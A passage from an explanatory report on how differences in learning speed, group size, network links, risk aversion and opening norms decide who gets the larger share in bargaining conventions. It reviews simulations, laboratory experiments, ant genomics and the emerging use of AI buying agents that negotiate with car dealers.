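The same distinction explains why Veller's result can be the opposite of the memory-based results. At k = 1.5, a demander who accommodates by mistake loses only 0.5, so a population can easily drift into accommodating. But the other side also gains only 0.5 by taking advantage of an accommodator, so people who choose the best reply respond only after many such errors. In a Moran process, the small loss from each error matters most, and the demanding side usually breaks the convention. When people choose best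 replies and all errors are equally likely, the number of errors needed matters most, and the accommodating side usually breaks the convention because only a third of its members have to demand more.

A small population with k = 1.5 is therefore at a disadvantage in the long run if its members copy one another and drift, but it has the advantage if they choose the best reply to what the other side has been doing and sometimes hold out for more.

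## Checking how each side learns and what it demands at first

A species with short generations adapts quickly, but two human groups can adapt at different speeds even when their members are equally good at learning. The best-studied reason is that one group is smaller.

### How group size creates a speed gap

Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, modelled a population of two groups in which pairs of people divide 10 units, each person demanding 4, 5 or 6. People meet partners at random from both groups and can make different demands of their own group and the other group. The two groups have the same preferences and abilities, and neither is prejudiced.

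Suppose the minority is 20% of the population. Minority members have 80% of their encounters with the majority, while majority members have 20% of theirs with the minority. A better demand of the other group therefore raises a minority member's payoff four times as much. Under the replicator dynamics, the minority's behavior towards the majority then changes roughly four times as fast as the majority's behavior towards the minority. With a 10% minority the ratio is nine, and with a 1% minority it is 99.

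When the groups were equal in size, nearly 60% of Bruner's simulations ended in an even split, and in the rest the two groups got the larger share equally often. When the minority was 1% of the population, about 62% ended with the minority demanding 4 and the majority 6, and under 7% ended with the minority demanding 6 and the majority 4.

A speed ratio of 99 is close to the extreme case, in which the fast side adopts the best reply to the slow side's opening demands. If every mix of the three demands is equally likely in the majority, the best reply is 4 for 62% of the mixes, 5 for 30% and 6 for 8%. These figures are very close to the simulated ones.

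Keeping more to one's own group does not help the minority avoid this outcome. If people meet their own group more often than chance predicts, a 20% minority might have 64% of its encounters with the majority, while the majority has 16% of its encounters with the minority. The minority's share is still four times the majority's, and Bruner found the unequal outcome just as likely, although the minority suffers from it less often. Mistakes about group membership matter more. With a 25% minority, the disadvantage disappeared once people misidentified more than about 5% of their partners.

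Small size can also be an advantage. Bruner simulated two groups choosing between a coffeehouse and a teahouse, where each group prefers a different place but would rather meet than not. A minority of 5% got its preferred place in over 64% of runs. If the better meeting is worth 2 and the worse one 1, this is the two-strategy game with k = 0, and the result is close to the two-thirds limit for a fast side.

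Higher stakes can speed up one side too. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (Handfield and Zollman, 2025) models junior and senior researchers who must agree on how to order their names before they collaborate. The collaboration fails only if the junior insists on always being listed first while the senior insists on ordering by contribution. The convention that puts the senior last was more likely to evolve when seniors were expected to contribute more, because they then lose more from a failed collaboration, so they adapt faster and give way. Handfield and Zollman suggest that running many collaborations at once could have the same effect.

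Stakes are harder to interpret than group size. Raising all of one side's payoffs in proportion changes only how fast it adapts, but raising only what it loses when a deal fails also raises its tipping point. The authorship result probably reflects both effects.

### Which learning rules produce the gap

Group size creates a speed gap only if people learn faster when more is at stake or when they have more encounters to learn from. Bruner compared several standard learning rules, and the last row of the table adds the memory-based rule that O'Connor used.

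| Learning rule | How people change their demands | Does the smaller group adapt faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Strategies spread in proportion to their lead over the group's average payoff | Yes |
| Logit | People usually pick the better strategy, and more reliably when its lead is large | Yes |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | People move to strategies that beat the average, including ones nobody uses yet | Yes |
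| Smith | People compare two strategies and switch more often when the difference is large | Yes |
| Myopic best response | A fixed share of each group switches to the best reply to current behavior | No |
| Memory-based best response | People reply to the demands they remember from the other group | Yes |

Under myopic best response, a person who gets a turn to update switches to the better demand, however small the gain. The same share of each group updates, so the two groups adapt equally fast. Bruner notes that this would change if the same number of people updated in each group, because that number would be a larger share of the minority.

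Memory-based agents also choose best replies, but they need encounters to form memories. In a population with 18 majority members and 2 minority members, a minority member has nine times as many encounters with the other group as a majority member does. Anyone applying this check therefore needs to know what triggers a change of behavior, not only that both sides choose best replies.

### Noisy learning

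A learner can also be less responsive because it often ignores payoffs. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied two players who reconsider their strategies in random order. Each compares its current payoff with the payoff the other strategy would give, and a sensitivity parameter determines how reliably it picks the better strategy.

In their snowdrift example, a demander gets 1.5 from an accommodator, who gets 0.1. Two accommodators get 1 each, and two demanders get nothing. The noisy player has a sensitivity of 2, and the sensitive player has a sensitivity of 16. When the noisy player is the accommodator and reconsiders, it switches to demanding 45% of the time, since it has only 0.1 to lose. The sensitive player would switch only 17% of the time in the same position. Once both are demanding, the sensitive player usually gives way at its next turn,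 which produces the convention the noisy player prefers. Over many rounds, the noisy player earns more.

This is a long-run effect, and it matches the earlier finding that weak selection helps a finite population when the tipping point is low, as it is in this example (0.17). When Couto and colleagues let sensitivity itself evolve, it stopped at a finite value in every snowdrift game with a tipping point below one half. It also did so in some games with a much higher tipping point, so the tipping point alone does not determine whether noise helps. Sensitivity also stayed finite in some games under each of four other learning rules, but the games differed by rule.

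### Simulations with individual agents

O'Connor tested whether the group-size effect still occurs in finite populations whose agents don't imitate each other. Each simulation had 10, 20 or 100 agents, and the larger group made up between 50% and 90% of them. In every round two random agents met and divided 10 units by demanding Low, 5 or High. Each agent used memory-based best response and could remember the last 2, 5, 7, 10 or 20 demands from each group. Agents started with no memories and made their first demands at random.

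The larger, slower-learning group had the advantage when L was 3, 4 or 4.5, and the smaller, faster-learning group had it when L was 1 or 2. (The results first published for L = 4.5 came from runs with a High demand of 6.5 instead of 5.5. O'Connor corrected them, and the main conclusions did not change.) Adding a 10% error rate and measuring the time spent near each convention gave similar results.

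The extreme-speed argument gives the same pattern. The percentages in the next table are for the case where all starting mixes of the slow side's three demands are equally likely.

| Demands | Extremely fast side gets Low | Even split | Extremely fast side gets High | Effect in O'Connor's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 80% | 17% | 2% | Red King |
| 4, 5, 6 | 62% | 30% | 8% | Red King |
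| 3, 5, 7 | 33% | 46% | 21% | Red King |
| 2, 5, 8 | 14% | 52% | 34% | weak Red Queen |
| 1, 5, 9 | 3% | 53% | 43% | weak Red Queen |

By this calculation, the advantage switches sides at an L of about 2.67, which agrees with the simulations, where it switched somewhere between 2 and 3.

In the simulations, the Red King effect was stronger than the table suggests, and the Red Queen effect was weaker. At L = 4.5 and with some settings, the larger group was almost certain to get the larger share. At L = 2, an even split was always the most likely outcome, and being in the minority helped only slightly.

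The random opening demands explain both differences. About a third of the majority starts at each demand, whereas the table averages over all possible mixes. Against that mix of equal thirds, a demand of 5 earns 3.33 and High earns at most 3. When L is 4 or 4.5, the minority's best reply is Low, and nearly every run starts in the region that favours the slow side. When L is 3 or less, the best reply is usually 5. Both groups then learn to demand half, and neither gains from the difference in speed. The fast group gets the larger share only when its members happen to meet unusually many Low demands early.

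O'Connor also let agents demand any whole number of units from 1 to 9. This produced a small Red Queen effect, which O'Connor attributes to high demands doing better at the start. High demands cannot have much of an early advantage, though. If all nine demands are equally common, a demand of d succeeds with probability (10 − d)/9 and earns d(10 − d)/9 on average. This average is highest at d = 5, and demands of 4 and 6 earn the same.

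### When the smaller group has more links

In the simulations above, any agent can meet any other. Rubin and O'Connor (2018), in *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, instead gave each agent a fixed set of collaborators. The networks had between 20 and 100 agents, and the minority made up 10% to 50% of them. In each round, every agent had a 10% chance of switching to the best reply to its collaborators' latest demands.

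Even splits between the groups were the most common result. With demands of 4, 5 and 6, a small minority was more likely to end up with 4 than with 6. This looks like a Red King effect, but the two groups updated equally often, so neither was faster.

The minority was at a disadvantage because its members had more links to the other group on average. Every link between the groups has one end in each, so the smaller group has more of them per member. With 10 majority members, 5 minority members and 10 links between the groups, a majority member has one such link on average and a minority member has two. If the first demands are random, a majority member with one link is equally likely to do best with 4, 5 or 6. A minority member with two links does best with 4 if either partner demands 6 (probability 5/9), and with 6 only if both partners demand 4 (probability 1/9).

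Rubin and O'Connor found no Red Queen effect at higher values of H. With demands of 1, 5 and 9, a member with two links does best by demanding 5 in five cases out of nine, 9 in three and 1 in one. Additional links bring an agent's partners closer to an even mix of the three demands. The best reply to an even mix is Low if L is above 3.33 and 5 if L is below. More links can therefore push a group towards the smaller share or an even split, but they do not give it the larger share.

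A network can produce inequality even without groups. In *Structural Inequality in Collaboration Networks*, Ventura (2022) used the same updating rule with agents who differed only in network position, and some still ended up with less. So when people have unequal numbers of contacts, an unequal outcome is weak evidence of a speed effect.

### Risk aversion

So far, 8 units have been worth exactly four times as much as 2. A risk-averse person values each additional unit less than the one before, so 8 units are worth less than four times as much as 2, and gambling on the larger share is less attractive. If u(x) is the value of x units and a failed deal is worth nothing, Low and High are equally good when

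u(L) = p · u(H), which gives p* = u(L)/u(H)

O'Connor used the function u(x) = 3 ln(x + 1). At L = 2, u(L) is 3 ln 3 and u(H) is 3 ln 9, exactly twice as much, so the tipping point rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

| Demands | p* without risk aversion | p* with O'Connor's function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With only two demands, risk aversion would cancel the fast side's advantage at L = 2 without reversing it. O'Connor's agents could also demand 5, which makes High even riskier, and their Red Queen effect became a Red King effect. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, an extremely fast side's chance of getting 2 rises from 14% to 36%, and its chance of getting 8 falls from 34% to 13%.

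The small Red Queen effect in the nine-demand game also reversed. When all nine demands are equally common, risk aversion lowers the demand with the highest average value from 5 to 3, so a group that learns quickly starts by asking for less than half.

When the speed gap is very large, only the fast side's attitude to risk matters, because only its tipping point determines the outcome. O'Connor cites survey evidence that people with fewer assets are more risk-averse, and concludes that poor minorities should suffer more from fast learning than wealthy ones. Risk-seeking people would have lower tipping points. If they valued each share at its square, for example, the tipping point for demands of 4 and 6 would fall from 0.67 to 0.44, and speed would become an advantage.

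### Suspicion of outsiders

O'Connor's other two changes keep the same payoffs and alter only the first demands. In one, agents are suspicious of strangers. An agent that has never met a member of the other group demands High with probability a, and otherwise picks a demand at random. After that first meeting, it responds to its memories as usual.

Suspicion lasts longer in the larger group. With 18 majority members and 2 minority members, each minority member has met majority members nine times by the time the average majority member has met a minority member once. Early on, minority members therefore mostly remember the opening demands of suspicious majority members.

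A very fast side replies to whatever the slow side demands at first, so the level of suspicion needed to change its reply can be calculated. If a share a of the majority opens with High and the rest choose at random, demanding 5 earns (10/3)(1 − a) on average. Low becomes the best reply when

a > 1 − 0.3L

The threshold is 10% at L = 3, 40% at L = 2 and 70% at L = 1. At L = 4, Low is the best reply without any suspicion.

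The simulation results shifted in the same direction. In a population of 20 with a 90% majority and L = 3, full suspicion raised the majority's chance of getting the larger share from 20% to about 85%. At L = 2, increasing suspicion turned the Red Queen effect into a Red King effect.

### Existing norms

People may also bring a discriminatory norm with them from elsewhere. O'Connor's example is a workplace where nearly everyone used to come from one social group, such as law when women first entered it. In this version, with some probability, majority members open with High and minority members open with Low. Otherwise, both choose at random.

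This also strengthened the Red King effect at L = 3 and reversed the Red Queen effect at L = 2. The majority opens as it does under suspicion, so a very fast minority gives way at the same thresholds. At moderate speeds, the norm has a further effect because the minority often opens with Low, and a majority member who remembers only a Low demand does best by demanding High. A less responsive minority might have held out long enough for the majority to learn to demand less.

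As in the two-demand game, generous openings by the slow side would have the opposite effect. Suppose the demands are 4, 5 and 6, which normally favour the slow side. If more than 57% of the slow side open with 4 out of habit and the rest choose at random, the fast side's best reply is 6, and a very fast side takes the larger share.

### What happens when a learner looks ahead

All of the learning models so far assume that each learner reacts to past or current play and never chooses a demand to influence what the other side will learn. This is true of the replicator dynamics, Young's bargainers with long or short memories, and the Hawk-Dove agents that Amadae and Watts simulated. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that machine learning developers also typically train agents in multi-agent settings to improve their own policies without considering how their actions will affect others' future learning.

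A simple example shows how much the assumption matters. Two people repeatedly divide 10 units, each demanding either 4 or 6. One of them, the learner, always makes the best reply to the last ten demands they faced. Those were all 4, so the learner demands 6. The other person could accept 4 forever. But if they demand 6 four times in a row, four of the ten demands the learner remembers will be 6, and the learner's best reply becomes 4. The other person loses 16 units in the four failed deals but gains 2 extra units in every later round, so they make up the loss after eight more rounds.

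One failed deal would be enough to change the learner's reply if it remembered only two demands, but it would take seven if it remembered 20. It therefore takes fewer failed deals to make a fast learner accommodate. The same holds for demands of 2 and 8, where the tipping point would otherwise give the fast learner an advantage. There, the learner gives way after two failed deals if it remembers two demands and after eight if it remembers ten.

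In a large population, anyone who holds out bears the whole loss, while others in the same group share the benefit. An individual can still gain by looking ahead. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal-Experience*, added one rational player to a large population of people who learn from their own encounters. Changes in behavior can spread from person to person, and the rational player sometimes gains by giving up an immediate payoff.

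Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested foresight with agents built on a small language model. The agents played repeated games of Chicken, in which each convention gives one agent a payoff of 3 and the other 1. When both agents treated the opponent as fixed, each run settled on one of the two conventions, and each agent averaged 2 across runs. The researchers then trained one agent to maximise its total payoff over a period in which its opponent updated five times. That agent averaged 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. Early in training, the agent with foresight began swerving much less often, and its opponent learned to swerve.

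The opponent's starting behavior made almost no difference. The far-sighted agent averaged 3.00 against opponents that initially swerved about 75% of the time and 2.95 against those that swerved about 25% of the time. A rule based on opening demands would not have predicted this. But the far-sighted agent was also the slower learner, updating only once for every five updates by its opponent. Garcia Segura and colleagues showed that giving an ordinary learner a longer record of past play did not reproduce the result, but they did not separate the effect of foresight from that of slower updating.

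Whoever sets the learning speed can also be the one who looks ahead. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose pricing algorithms always move towards higher immediate profit, with each owner choosing a learning rate in advance. The algorithms end at the competitive price whatever the rates, so speed affects only the profits along the way and not which convention is reached. An owner may prefer a slower algorithm if its price cuts make the rival's algorithm cut faster. In one example with the rival's rate fixed at 1, the most profitable rate was about 0.91. If price cuts slow the rival down, a faster algorithm is always better.

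Owners of bargaining algorithms would have a similar choice, and the better speed would depend on the tipping point. If both chose the same extreme speed, neither would adapt faster than the other, and each would be equally likely to get the larger share.

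## Testing the predictions against people and nature

With demands of 4 and 6, the models predict that a small group will end up with the smaller share because it learns faster than the large group. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019) tested this prediction on 112 people who bargained for money.

### A minority of two and a majority of six

In their experiment, Mohseni and colleagues ran 14 sessions of 100 rounds, each with eight participants randomly assigned to a majority of six or a minority of two. In every round, each minority member played with a majority member while the other four majority members waited. A minority member therefore played all 100 rounds and a majority member about 33, so minority members had three times as many chances to learn.

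Each player chose 4 or 6, then saw the other's choice and both payoffs. If both chose 6, neither received anything. These demands have a tipping point of 0.67, and the experimenters picked them because they should produce a particularly strong Red King effect. No session used demands that should produce a Red Queen effect under the models. Participants could not ask for 5, because people in laboratories strongly favour even splits. They also did not know there were two groups, since group labels alone can change how people treat one another. Each person received a fixed $7 plus their average payoff from five randomly selected rounds.

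Over the first 20 rounds, the two groups chose 4 about equally often. Over the last 20, the minority chose it 69% of the time and the majority 50%. Mohseni and colleagues report only choices, but the difference in earnings can be calculated from them. Two players who make the same choice earn the same amount, and when their choices differ, the one who chose 6 earns 2 units more. Minority members therefore earned about 0.4 units less per encounter than majority members. Under a full convention, with the minority always choosing 4 and the majority always choosing 6, they would have earned 2 units less.

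The gap was significant (p = 0.04), but the test's power was only 0.58, so an experiment this size would miss a real effect this strong 42% of the time. The experimenters call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. Their p-value matches a one-sided test, which counts only a minority disadvantage as evidence. A two-sided test gives about 0.08 from the mean and variance they report, and just under 0.05 from their session-by-session figures, which have a slightly higher mean. The gap also grew significantly from the first 20 rounds to the last 20 (p = 0.027), but that test had low power too.

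Results varied widely between sessions. The minority chose 4 more often than the majority in nine of the 14, and in seven of those the gap was more than 25 percentage points. In one session the gap was 41 points in the other direction. If group size made no difference, nine or more sessions would still go against the minority about 21% of the time, so the evidence comes from the size of the gaps rather than the count. The experimenters' simulation of this setup, which used memory-based best response, put the majority ahead in 65% of runs. They warn against taking that figure very seriously, but it suggests how small the expected effect was. Counting sessions alone, an experimenter would need about 70 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 65% from even odds.

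In the simulation, every run ended at a convention. Only one of the sessions with human participants came close, with the minority choosing 4 in all of the last 20 rounds and the majority choosing 6 in 92% of its encounters. In another session the minority also chose 4 every time, so majority members could have earned 6 in every encounter, but they chose 4 about a quarter of the time. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that some people disliked taking more than their partner or preferred the safe choice. Some participants stuck with one choice even when it cost them money.

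Across all sessions, majority members also had little to gain from demanding more. Against partners who choose 4 in 69% of encounters, choosing 6 earns 4.1 on average, while choosing 4 earns 4. By the end, the minority had only just passed the tipping point, and the majority had played too few rounds to learn much from such a small difference in earnings.

Ten of the sessions took place online and four in a university laboratory, because the online platform changed its software partway through. The results did not differ significantly between the two settings, though with so few sessions the comparison could have missed even a large difference.

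### Buyers who hear about more deals

In that experiment, the group with more experience of the other side got less. Gallo (2011), in *Bargaining and social structure*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about markets without posted prices. Buyers and sellers meet in pairs and play the demand game, as in Young's model of memory and mistakes. Before each deal, a buyer hears from other buyers in the same social network about some of the sellers' past demands, and usually makes the best reply to them. Sellers do the same with buyers' past demands.

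In the long run, everyone on the same side of the market gets the same share, and its size depends on the least connected people on each side. As in Young's model, people who hear about few deals concede after only a few unusual demands, and the other side then learns to ask for more from everyone. If shares are again proportional to sample sizes and the least informed buyer learns of half as many deals as the least informed seller, each buyer gets 3⅓ of the 10 units, however well informed the other buyers are. A group with a limited number of links therefore gets the largest share by spreading them evenly among its members.

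*Communication Networks in Markets* (Gallo, 2020) reports a laboratory test of this, and *Networks in the laboratory* (Choi, Gallo and Kariv, 2015) describes the design. People in groups of six played buyers for 50 rounds, and a computer played the seller. Each person had a fixed position in one of four networks. Before making a demand, a buyer saw only a random sample of the seller's past demands to the buyers linked to them.

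| Network of six buyers | Links in total | Links of the least connected buyer | Demands the buyers settled on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has four links | 12 | 4 | highest |
| Circle | 6 | 2 | in between |
| Circle of four, plus two people with one link each | 6 | 1 | lowest |
| Star, with one person linked to all the others | 5 | 1 | lowest |

The middle two rows are the most informative comparison because both networks have six links, so the total amount of communication cannot explain why buyers in the plain circle did better. The two networks at the bottom gave indistinguishable results, as the model predicts for groups whose least connected member has one link. A person's position within a network did not affect their final demand. Choi and colleagues report the ranking of the networks but not the size of the gaps between them.

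A computer played the seller, so the experiment shows how information affects the demands of one group of people, but not what happens when two groups adapt to each other at different speeds.

The two experiments are compatible, because extra information can make a group either more or less responsive. Minority members in the first experiment had more encounters and so more chances to change their behaviour. Well-connected buyers in Gallo's experiment based each decision on a larger sample, so any one unusual demand affected them less. In the models' terms, the minority was fast and the well-connected buyers were slow, and the slower side did better in both experiments. Predicting how a well-informed group will fare therefore requires knowing whether the information gives it more chances to change course or makes it steadier each time it chooses.

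Gallo also uses the model to explain why Asian buyers at New York's Fulton fish market paid white sellers significantly less than white buyers did for the same fish. In this explanation, the Asian buyers had a denser network and so learned more about the day's prices. This fits the finding that the price difference appeared only after a few hours. Prices also varied less among Asian buyers as time went on, while the variation among white buyers did not change. But the evidence for the denser network comes from field observations and sociological studies of immigrant communities, and sellers may have had other reasons to charge the two groups different prices.

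### Ants that live in plants

Biologists cannot easily watch two species settle on a convention, but they can measure how fast species evolve. Rubin and Moreau (2016), in *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, sequenced the genomes of seven related ant species. Three live only in the hollow thorns, trunks or leaf stalks of particular plants and attack anything that tries to eat the plant. The other four are generalists that flee from attackers. The three plant-dwelling species evolved their partnerships separately, so the traits they share are less likely to come from a common ancestor.

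The DNA of each plant-dwelling species had changed faster than that of its closest generalist relative, both inside and outside genes. But one plant-dwelling species had a lower rate of silent changes, which leave proteins the same, than a more distant generalist. Rubin and Moreau suggest that a close mutualism may create pressures similar to those on parasites, which also tend to have fast-changing genomes.

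Some biologists had argued that selection should slow evolution in mutualists, because each partner is adapted to the other's most common form and loses by changing. The ant genomes are evidence against that idea, but not against the Red King effect, which is about which partner gains when the two evolve at different speeds.

The models depend on how fast an ant evolves relative to its plant, but the seven genomes show only that some ants evolve faster than others. To find out who gains, a researcher would need to compare the ants' rates of evolution with those of their plants. The researcher would also need to measure how much food and shelter the plant gives, how much protection it gets in return, and what each side loses when the partnership fails. If the ants already evolve much faster than their plants, evolving even faster would change little, because the effect of a speed gap levels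 off.

The adaptation rate measures how fast behaviour responds to payoffs, not how fast DNA changes. Many of the DNA changes lie outside genes. Of about 4,000 genes with reliable estimates, 376 had a consistently higher ratio of protein-altering to silent changes in the plant-dwelling ants, and 772 had a higher ratio in the generalists. A faster-changing genome is therefore not clear evidence of faster adaptation. Rubin and Moreau think weaker selection against harmful mutations may explain part of the difference.

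By another measure, the plant-dwelling ants are slower than generalists. Their colonies grow for several years before producing reproductive offspring, while generalist colonies start several times sooner. In the finite-population model of Veller and colleagues, generation time can affect which species gains in the short run, but mutation rate has little or no effect. Rubin and Moreau found changes in several genes for copying and repairing DNA that might have raised the ants' mutation rate. If a higher mutation rate fully explains why the ants' genomes change fast, then in the model that speed would make almost no difference to how the ants and their plants divide the benefits.

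### What the models can support without more evidence

Some philosophers have used the cultural models to better understand sexist and racist discrimination in academic collaborations. In *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, Feiten (2023) argues that none of the three main defences of this practice gives it strong support in its present form. The first is structural similarity, the idea that a model resembles real bargaining closely enough for its results to apply there. The second is confirmation by experiment. The third treats the models as how-possibly explanations, meaning accounts of how a difference in learning speed could produce discrimination, with no claim that it did.

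The modellers gave their best reply before the objection was raised. O'Connor argues that the effect is robust because it does not depend on one learning rule or on infinite populations. Mohseni and colleagues add that highly simplified models should not usually be taken at face value. They say such models draw attention to processes that researchers should then investigate, and show how little it takes for one group to end up with less. They do not claim that the Red King effect explains any particular case of inequality.

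The result holds across several models, so it is not an accident of one set of equations. People may still behave differently from the agents in these models, which leave out discussion, foresight and a sense of fairness. Fairness may matter a great deal, since the experimenters removed the even split to keep it from dominating the results and still suspect that fairness influenced some choices.

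The claim that the effect is possible is much easier to defend, and it has some practical value. Mohseni and colleagues point out that training people to be less biased may not be enough if ordinary self-interested learning also produces unequal terms. An organisation could reasonably check whether unequal terms remain after its training programme ends, but it could not use the models to estimate how much of any remaining inequality comes from group size.

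### The missing reversal

Experimental support would be much stronger if the same design produced a Red King effect with some demands and a Red Queen effect with others. A brief search for experiments from 2020 to 2026 with human participants found none that looked for this reversal or varied learning speed itself.

The reversal matters because the 2019 result may have a simpler explanation. Minority members played three times as many rounds as majority members, so they had more chances to see deals fail. That experience may have made them cautious enough to settle on the safe choice, regardless of what the majority did.

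Repeating the experiment with demands of 2 and 8 would separate the two explanations. The tipping point would then be 0.25. If about half of each group opens with the low demand, the minority should move towards 8 sooner and the majority should give way. But if experience simply makes people cautious, the minority should again choose the low demand more often. Failing to find the reversal would be harder to interpret, because people may object more strongly to a split of 2 and 8 and refuse to make the low demand at all.

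A test of learning speed itself would need to give both sides the same number of encounters. For example, two groups of four could play every round, with one group free to change its choices each time and the other only every third round. But members of the slow group would know they were locked in and might choose the high demand for that reason, like Schelling's driver throwing away the steering wheel. Running this version with both pairs of demands would help separate this effect from that of learning speed. Deliberate commitment should favour the slow group with both pairs, whereas the tipping-point test predicts that the fast group will do better with demands of 2 and 8.

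## Applying the checks to AI agents and people: players, quorums and payoffs

AI buying agents, which haggle for customers, already bargain with human sellers. CarEdge (2026), a US company whose agent emails and texts car dealers, counts 157,314 negotiations between July 2025 and 22 October 2026. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) also mentions Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms with its suppliers.

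A used-car sale shows how the 10 units could translate into dollars. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that bargained over a 2020 Toyota Camry. If the deal failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000. Any price in between is better for both, so they have $4,000 to divide and each unit is worth $400. With demands of 4 and 6, the car sells for $19,600 if buyers demand 6 and $20,400 if sellers do. With demands of 3 and 7, it sells for $19,200 if buyers demand 7 and $20,800 if sellers do.

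If the agents adapt faster than the sellers, any conclusion about the effect of that speed has to be inferred from the models, because the evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't cover any market for long enough to show a convention forming. The evidence does show who bargains with whom, how often sellers answer and how widely outcomes vary.

### Many sellers, but one bargain at a time

This kind of haggling is unlikely to work like the group snowdrift game, even when an agent approaches dozens of sellers. In Digital Dealer's *Inside the Live AI Car Shopping Demo That Tested 100 Dealerships* (2026), CarEdge chief executive Zach Shefska describes sending agents to 100 dealers during a conference talk. Each quote was still an offer from one dealer to one buyer. A dealer's price cut helps only the buyer who accepts it and may take a sale from the other dealers, whereas a driver who shovels snow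 gets everyone home.

The same is true when several buyers approach one seller. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller run by a language model bargains with three buyers at once, and the first completed sale ends the negotiation for all of them, so a buyer who offers more leaves the other two with nothing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, competing buyers raised the price of a lab-grown ruby to $65, from an asking price of $60.

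The low tipping points of large snowdrift groups therefore do not apply to this kind of haggling. Additional sellers still help a buyer, because the buyer can go to another seller if a deal fails. That benefit belongs in the no-deal payoff, so treating it as a group-size effect as well would count it twice.

### A shared resource: the sellers' attention

The snowdrift game fits a different problem between agents and people, that of keeping sellers answering. Shefska told Smith (2025), in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*, that CarEdge charges $40 a month to keep people who are only testing the technology from flooding dealers. CBT News, a trade outlet, expects calls and emails from buyers' bots to overwhelm dealers. If dealers stop answering, both sides lose sales.

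The companies that operate the agents could prevent this by screening out customers who are not serious, or dealers could prevent it by filtering their messages. Both sides benefit if either does the work, but each would rather the other did it. If one dealer interacts with one operator, and the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1, this is the two-strategy game with k = 1.5.

With several operators, the two sides need different quorums. A dealer's filter works whatever other dealers do. One operator's screening achieves little if the others keep sending junk. Suppose four operators contact the same dealer, and any one of them can flood it. If the dealer doesn't filter, screening pays an operator only when the other three are likely enough to screen too. If a share s of operators screen, that requires

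2s³ > 1, or s above about 79%

Once every operator screens, screening is stable, because any operator that stopped would lose its own access to the dealer. But this state is hard to reach: from evenly spread starting mixes, operators begin to move towards screening only about 6% of the time. Filtering by dealers is much easier to reach, so dealers would usually take on the burden in this example. A market with one dominant operator avoids this problem because that operator's screening is enough.

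CarEdge's fee shows that an operator may screen customers without waiting for its competitors. But the fee also brings in revenue, so it is weak evidence about what operators would do if screening only cost them money.

Some evidence suggests that dealers ignore agents, but it doesn't show that agents have worn out their patience. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* (2026) reported in September that 32% of CarEdge's approaches got no response, and the company's October figures put the share at 36%. However, the newest approaches had had less time to get a reply. CarEdge may also have changed how it counts, since its reported savings rose from about $40 million to $74.1 million in the same six weeks or so, an increase more than twice what its recent daily average of $346,000 would produce. It is therefore unknown whether agents and dealers will end up in a contest over upkeep.

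### Who needs others to act first

An ordinary sale is unlikely to need a quorum on either side. A dealer who accepts the smaller share gets the sale even if every other dealer holds out, and an agent that accepts a higher price gets the car whatever other agents do. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some online retailers accept shopping agents while others, including Amazon, block them, so retailers can evidently make that choice individually.

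Holding out works better for a seller when the other sellers hold out too. If an agent has approached six sellers and each has a 20% chance of conceding, there is a 74% chance that at least one will. A seller who insists on the larger share can then lose the sale to a competitor. But this is not a quorum in the model's sense, because a seller doesn't need anyone else's help to make accommodating worthwhile.

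Some group decisions require a minimum number of people to agree. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. All 2,234 participants were people, but the experimenters presented some of them to the others as AI. In groups where only some players were presented as AI, those players joined 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for the others, and earned about 18% less per round.

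That rule sets a quorum for agreement, which is different from a quorum of accommodators. A player who accepts a small share completes a deal for its partners, but the deal need not give the third player anything, so the snowdrift formulas do not apply. The experiment suggests another reason for agents to do worse in groups. Most of the earnings gap came from smaller shares within agreements, and Godazgar and colleagues attribute only 29% of it to being left out. Describing the AI as acting for a human made little difference to the estimated gap, though the data do not rule out a small effect.

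### What a failed deal costs each side

A buying agent is likely to have a better fallback than a person who negotiates with one seller at a time, because it can approach other sellers meanwhile. The size of this advantage depends on whether those sellers reply. In Shefska's demonstration, 92 of the 100 dealers replied within a day, 62 gave some price information and 33 gave the full price breakdown the agents requested.

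As a cautious estimate, suppose each additional seller has a 33% chance of making a usable offer, independently of the others, and that the agent settles for Low with any seller who does. An agent that has approached two other sellers then has a 55% chance of getting at least one usable offer. If Low is 4 units, its fallback is worth about 2.2. The no-deal formula gives these tipping points for the agents:

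| Other sellers approached | Fallback (demands of 4 and 6) | p* | Fallback (demands of 3 and 7) | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.21 | 2.6 | 0.09 |

With demands of 4 and 6, extremely fast agents win from 33% of starting points when they have no other seller and from 79% when they have five.

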